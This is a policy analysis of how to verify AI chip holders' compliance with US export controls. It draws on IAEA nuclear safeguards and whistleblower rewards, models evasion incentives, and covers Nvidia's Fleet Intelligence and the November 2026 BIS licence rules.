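The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026. A House version, introduced in November 2025, had left committee on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). In June, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the Senate bill as pending in the House. Senators have also tried a slower route through a spending bill. In July 2025, a Senate panel approved an amendment asking the Commerce Department to design a whistleblower programme and report back, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

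The model for the chip reporting programme is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) programme for reporting financial fraud. IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits the SEC programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, and expects fines to cover the cost of the chip version.

That record may not transfer fully, because the reward is a share of the money BIS collects, and a front company may have very little. At 10 to 30 percent, a whistleblower would receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine on a large server manufacturer, but only $100,000 to $300,000 if BIS collects $1 million from a front company before the money disappears. The bill would therefore appeal most to employees of established suppliers, who can see suspicious orders but not the inside of the warehouse. A warehouse worker in Southeast Asia would often know more, but could expect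 a smaller reward and might find it hard to use an American law against a local employer.

Even so, the bill gives employees a reason to report that does not depend on their employer's interests. GIDEP relies mainly on reports from companies, but paying individuals makes more sense when the company is hiding the problem.

### How nuclear inspectors deal with a possibly unwilling state

Nuclear safeguards are the main precedent for inspecting a holder who may be hiding something. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material so that other countries can be confident none of it is going into weapons. The inspected state keeps the material throughout and may have a strong reason to deceive the inspectors.

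The system combines several methods.

1. **Accounts.** The state declares what nuclear material it has and where. The IAEA regards checking these accounts as its fundamental measure.
2. **Independent measurement.** Inspectors count items, choose some to measure, and compare the results with the declaration and the operator's records.
3. **Seals and surveillance.** Between visits, seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved or opened what the inspectors have already checked.
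4. **Follow-up.** If a seal or camera indicates a problem, the inspectors measure the material again.

Some IAEA seals are passive. They have no electronics, and inspectors use them once and identify them by a number and a unique pattern on the body. Others are active, with a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of cable and records each time somebody opens or closes it. Some can report to inspectors remotely. The *Safeguards Glossary* warns that an intact seal is not enough, and that inspectors must also examine the container and how the seal is attached. An intruder might otherwise get in through the back of the container without touching the seal. The agency also has its equipment assessed for weaknesses before using it.

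For AI chips, seals would be most useful in warehouses, where location checks don't work. An inspector could test a sample, seal the crates, and check the seals on the next visit instead of testing the same servers again. Seals can also stop a holder from showing the same servers twice. The IAEA uses them to make sure inspectors verify each item only once, and to "freeze" material they have not yet been able to measure.

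Working racks are harder to seal because technicians have to open them. A company that replaced about 45 chips a year would break a seal almost every week. Cameras may work better for these racks. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

Honest companies would also benefit from how the IAEA handles anomalies. The *Safeguards Glossary* states that an anomaly does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. If an operator has to break a seal in an emergency, the agency expects a report by the fastest means available. A data centre that broke a seal during a fire could report it, let an inspector test the chips again and avoid an accusation of smuggling.

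### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Chips are easier to count than uranium because each can have its own identity, but they are also easier to move unnoticed. Nuclear material gives off radiation, so the IAEA can install detectors at doorways. It can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. A chip that is switched off emits nothing distinctive, and a server that has left the building leaves no comparable trace, so chip inspectors depend much more on records of what should be there.

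Chip inspectors would also have far more places to check than the IAEA, which carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world has around 22 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power. Inspectors can sample a large data centre almost as easily as a small one, but 100 small sites need 100 visits. If a smuggler's chips are spread across many small companies, random inspections may never reach most of them.

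The IAEA has limited resources, so it concentrates on the material that a state could turn into a weapon soonest. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that routes to a weapon taking two years or less generally receive more frequent and intensive checks than longer ones. A chip inspectorate could similarly concentrate on the newest processors and on companies whose orders have grown suddenly.

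Private ownership is a more basic difficulty. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which can order a power company to let inspectors in. The United States can make inspections a condition of an export licence, but it can't force a company in another country to open its warehouse. A cloud provider may also not want an inspector near servers that hold customers' data.

Even the IAEA depends on states' agreement. It had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, but 47 of them had not brought into force the additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The agency describes safeguards as a "cooperative effort" and agrees practical arrangements with states in advance. Inspections arranged in advance can still be unpredictable, because a company can know which doors an inspector may open and how long a test will take without knowing which servers the inspector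 will choose.

Inspectors used these powers to expose a long deception in Iran, but they could not determine whether the undeclared nuclear material was still outside their control. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three locations that were part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Iran also stopped following a rule that required it to give early information about new facilities, which further reduced what the agency could verify.

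After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, the IAEA had to negotiate how its inspectors would return. In July, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It could not meet that goal at a site its inspectors were unable to enter.

Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. For AI chips, the licence or sales contract would have to include that rule before delivery, because a holder who already has the chips has little reason to agree to it.

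## Giving chip holders a reason to cooperate

Buyers of electronic parts already have a reason to cooperate. A government or manufacturer could try to give holders of AI chips a similar reason by offering a benefit they keep only while they comply. The Pentagon's safe harbour for contractors that promptly report counterfeits works similarly.

### Adding a benefit to the evasion condition

Let *B* be the value of the benefit. A holder that diverts its chips now gives up *B* as well as paying for the evasion and risking a penalty, so evasion pays only when

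(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* − *e* > *B*.

The break-even detection rate falls to

*p* < (*G* − *e* − *B*)/(*G* + *F*).

In the earlier illustrative example, the holder gained $100,000 by diverting four chips, faced a penalty of $400,000 and spent $20,000 on evasion. Without a cooperation benefit, diversion was profitable if the chance of being caught was below 16%. A benefit worth $30,000 lowers this threshold to 50,000/500,000, or 10%. A verifier that caught one diversion in eight (12.5%) would deter this holder only with the benefit. If the benefit were worth more than $80,000, diversion would lose money even with no chance of being caught.

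The formula assumes that the holder loses *B* by diverting the chips, whether or not anyone notices. Many benefits last until the verifier catches the holder. A smuggler that can keep buying from the manufacturer in the meantime loses its supply only with probability *p*, so the benefit is really an addition to the penalty, and evasion pays when

*p* < (*G* − *e*)/(*G* + *F* + *B*).

With the same numbers, the break-even rate is 80,000/530,000, or about 15%, which is hardly lower than with no benefit. A benefit makes much difference only if it is very large or ends when the chip leaves.

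A refundable deposit would give chip holders a financial reason to keep their chips and have them checked. If a holder paid $7,500 per chip and got it back only after years of successful checks, four missing chips would cost it $30,000, even if nobody accused it of smuggling. It could avoid the loss only by faking the checks. But an honest company with 10,000 chips would have $75 million tied up, costing it $6 million a year at 8% interest.

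### What a smuggler would miss

Ordinary commercial benefits cost honest holders less than a deposit, but smugglers can often replace them or do without.

| Benefit | When a smuggler loses it | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker export approval | When the verifier catches it | Buy through another company |
| Continued supply | When the verifier catches it | Buy from resellers, or close down |
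| Warranty and repair | When the chip leaves | Leave the customer to buy spares |
| Software updates | When the chip leaves, if updates depend on a location check | Sell the chip with its existing software |
| Higher legal resale value | When the chip leaves | Sell it for more on the grey market |
| Fleet monitoring | When it disconnects the chip | Use other monitoring software |

Export approval is probably the most valuable of these to a large company. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that checks would let the United States send more chips to countries it only partly trusts. US officials have tried similar bargains. Capacity's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight* describes a scheme that made it easier to export to data centres that had already passed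 a check. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

Even at $25,000 each, the price of an older H100, 35,000 chips would cost $875 million. A company expecting orders of that size has a lot to lose by smuggling a few servers. If approval were worth $2 million to the holder in the example, who would lose it only if caught, the break-even detection rate would fall to 3.2%.

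Nvidia can use its control of supply in the same way. It has told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). It also reportedly requires neoclouds, specialist companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power, to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips. It can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Taking chips back could also help with tracking, because chips waiting in a warehouse can't respond to a location check.

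Warranties and technical support seem to be weaker incentives. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had argued that data centres built with smuggled chips would fail because they need "continuing support". But *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. If the chips were useless without support, customers would soon stop paying up to twice the normal price for them.

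Spare chips could substitute for much of the warranty. Staff at one US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of GPUs a year. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would need about 23 replacements over five years. A smuggler's customer could buy those spares in advance, adding only about 2% to its costs.

Software updates could matter more if they installed only on chips that had recently passed a location check. A smuggler's customer would lose access to updates and so would pay less for the chips. If each chip sold for $5,000 less without updates, the gain from diverting four would fall from $100,000 to $80,000. With no other benefit, the break-even detection rate would fall from 16% to 12.5%. However, a chip can keep running its existing software, and smugglers would have a reason to look for ways around the restriction.

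A higher resale price is unlikely to stop a smuggler. An honest buyer might pay 5% more for a used chip with a complete record, which is $1,250 on a $25,000 chip. A smuggler could gain $25,000 by selling the same chip at double its original price. The premium would be more likely to influence careless holders, who might otherwise not bother to register a sale.

Customers may also want proof of a chip's origin without wanting anyone to track it. Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that a tracking method involving secure rooms at a subcontractor would have raised a $2 microcontroller to $5. Infineon decided against it and instead gives customers cryptographic proof that the chip came from Infineon.

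### Fleet Intelligence: from free tool to requirement

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the best example so far of a tracking tool that also offers customers something they want. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as free, optional software. In a May 2026 blog post, the company promoted it as a way to see where GPUs are around the world, monitor their health and verify their integrity using cryptography, as summarised in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

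A company with data centres in several countries has good reasons to use Nvidia's monitoring software. It can find a failing GPU sooner or notice that someone has moved a server without permission. The same records could help the verifier, so an honest holder might provide them without extra reward. A smuggler gains little from monitoring a chip after selling it. The software is also open source, so a holder could probably build similar monitoring without sharing the results with Nvidia.

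In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence before they could become official Nvidia cloud partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A provider could still decline to register, but then it could not become a partner.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. It said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and Nvidia staff would keep checking chips at customers' sites. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date.

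Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their products' identity and location for BIS audits. That works well when the customer wants the audit to succeed. With an adversarial holder, the software's value depends on whether the holder can falsify its reports, so Nvidia's site checks will still be important.

### The November 2026 licence rules

Nvidia's requirement came less than two weeks after new US rules made approval much more valuable to companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all of which the agency considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. It also covers transfers within those countries, so a Malaysian company may need a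 licence to resell its chips to another Malaysian company.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The exemption gives a Malaysian company no reason to behave better, because it depends on where the company is based rather than on its record. A Malaysian company needs a licence, and would have more reason to accept tracking if doing so made approval quicker or more likely.

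The rule also restricts remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is again to future supply, so it matters most to companies that intend to keep buying.

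Host governments have a reason to cooperate too. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. A government that wants to avoid these measures might order a warehouse to let inspectors in.

Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with an Asian hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the licence rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and he worried that the rules would end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said that if promising to implement Fleet Intelligence could help his company get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

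Rudometkin is only one reseller, but his answer suggests that approval can persuade a company to accept a tool it might not otherwise use. A promise alone shouldn't be enough to win approval, though, because a front company would make the same promise. The verifier needs to be able to withdraw the benefit if the chips later stop responding.

The benefit also has to reach the companies that comply. A week after the rules took effect, Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, relayed a report that server makers including Dell and Supermicro had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. If honest companies can't get chips either, complying brings them no benefit and *B* falls to zero. In the example, the break-even detection rate would return to 16%, and it could go higher if the shortage raised the price of smuggled chips. At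 a gain of $120,000, it would be about 19%.

### Who joins when nobody has to

More than 100,000 GPUs is a respectable number for a new tool, but Nvidia plans to supply about as many for Solstice, a single US government supercomputer. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than four times as large.

Nvidia gave only a total, without saying who owned the GPUs or where they were. The owners may not all be volunteers, since some Southeast Asian providers may have joined to gain partner status. We can tell from the total that many GPUs can run the software, but not how many holders would agree to tracking if they had something to hide.

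Companies that join voluntarily are likely to be more honest than those that don't. If a group of 1,000 holders includes 20 smugglers, and 60% of the honest companies and one smuggler join, the members will be 588 honest companies and one smuggler. The other 392 honest companies and 19 smugglers will stay out. The manufacturer could truthfully report that almost none of its members had diverted chips, even if the tool had not caught or deterred anyone.

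Refusing to join is weak evidence of guilt, because in this example about 95% of the companies that stay out are honest. Some may already have their own monitoring software, or may not want to share information about their customers' equipment.

Requiring companies to join would make refusal more suspicious. If 95% of the honest companies joined but still only one smuggler did, the group outside would shrink to 49 honest companies and 19 smugglers, making 28% of the group smugglers. Inspectors could reasonably visit all 68. A sensible smuggler would therefore join and enrol only the chips it still had, so Nvidia would have to compare the number of chips each company enrolled with the number it had bought. A smuggler might also avoid the rule, which applies only to neoclouds, by posing as another kind of business.

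### Holders with nothing to lose

A company that never plans to buy again has no future supply to lose. Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers re-export chips through shell companies that then disappear. For such a holder, *B* is zero unless it has paid a deposit or the manufacturer still has some other leverage over it.

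Supply restrictions can also come too late. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to an export control list on 23 November 2026. The listing could limit the company's future purchases but could not recover any chips that had already gone missing.

The manufacturer can reduce this problem by selling to new customers in small batches and waiting for each batch to pass its checks before sending the next. A buyer who wanted 2,000 chips might get 200 at first, so a shell company that disappeared after the first batch would take only a tenth of the order. Small batches would also slow honest start-ups, and a patient smuggler could behave well until the largest batch arrived.

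State-backed holders may not care about commercial benefits. If four chips were worth $1 million to a government that could protect its agents from any penalty, the $30,000 benefit would lower the break-even detection rate only from 98% to 95%. The government might also be able to replace the benefit, for example by paying its own engineers to maintain the chips.

### When tracking puts customers off

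Chip holders also dislike being tracked, partly out of distrust. If a company would pay *t* to avoid tracking, the benefit is worth only *B* − *t* to it. When *B* is $30,000 and *t* is $10,000, the break-even rate in the example rises from 10% to 12%. If *t* were $35,000, the company would rather lose the benefit than accept tracking, even if it had no intention of smuggling.

The size of *t* may depend on who uses the data. Maarten Bron of Keysight, an electronics testing company, told Semiconductor Engineering that people worry about a government or bank using their location but readily share it with Instagram. A cloud company might likewise install Fleet Intelligence to find faulty GPUs, then object if a US audit used data from the same software as evidence.

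Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include chip and cloud companies, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate to verify chips' locations would make foreign customers doubt the privacy and reliability of American technology. He says Chinese companies would then market their products as "tracking-free". He accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify a chip's location. He also objects to the bill's mention of methods for checking what customers are running on their chips. He would rather give BIS more money and staff.

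China had already raised similar suspicions in 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "serious security issues" with the H20. As Schneier recounts, the regulator attributed its claims about location tracking and remote shutdown to American AI experts. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such features would give hackers a way in.

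The accusation combined location verification and remote shutdown, which are very different features. Confirming a chip's location doesn't require the ability to turn it off. Burga says verification gives attackers few new opportunities, whereas remote shutdown could create serious weaknesses. Foreign customers may not find that distinction reassuring, particularly if they suspect that a later update could add a shutdown feature. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because both could make overseas customers trust it less.

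Nvidia's sales in China did collapse. Quartz reports that Beijing warned state-linked companies against buying Nvidia products and urged them to use domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Huang said Nvidia's forecasts assumed no sales there. Two months after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 in China, the company had still sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

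Most of this has causes other than tracking. The United States had banned Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing wanted to build up its own industry, so sales would probably have fallen without any dispute over location software. Chinese buyers have also kept paying high prices for smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests that many of them still prefer those chips to Huawei's. Better evidence would come from a company in Malaysia or Brazil that could choose freely between an American chip with tracking and a Chinese one without it. Few companies will face that choice until Chinese suppliers can offer comparable chips in large numbers.

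A less intrusive check might lower *t*. Mark Tehranipoor, who co-wrote the 2013 survey of counterfeit parts and co-founded the security company Caspia Technologies, described one to Semiconductor Engineering. Neighbouring systems regularly contact each other, so they can detect when someone removes one, but they don't reveal where the group is. This could work well against a holder who sells some of its servers and keeps the rest, but a holder who moved them all together would pass.
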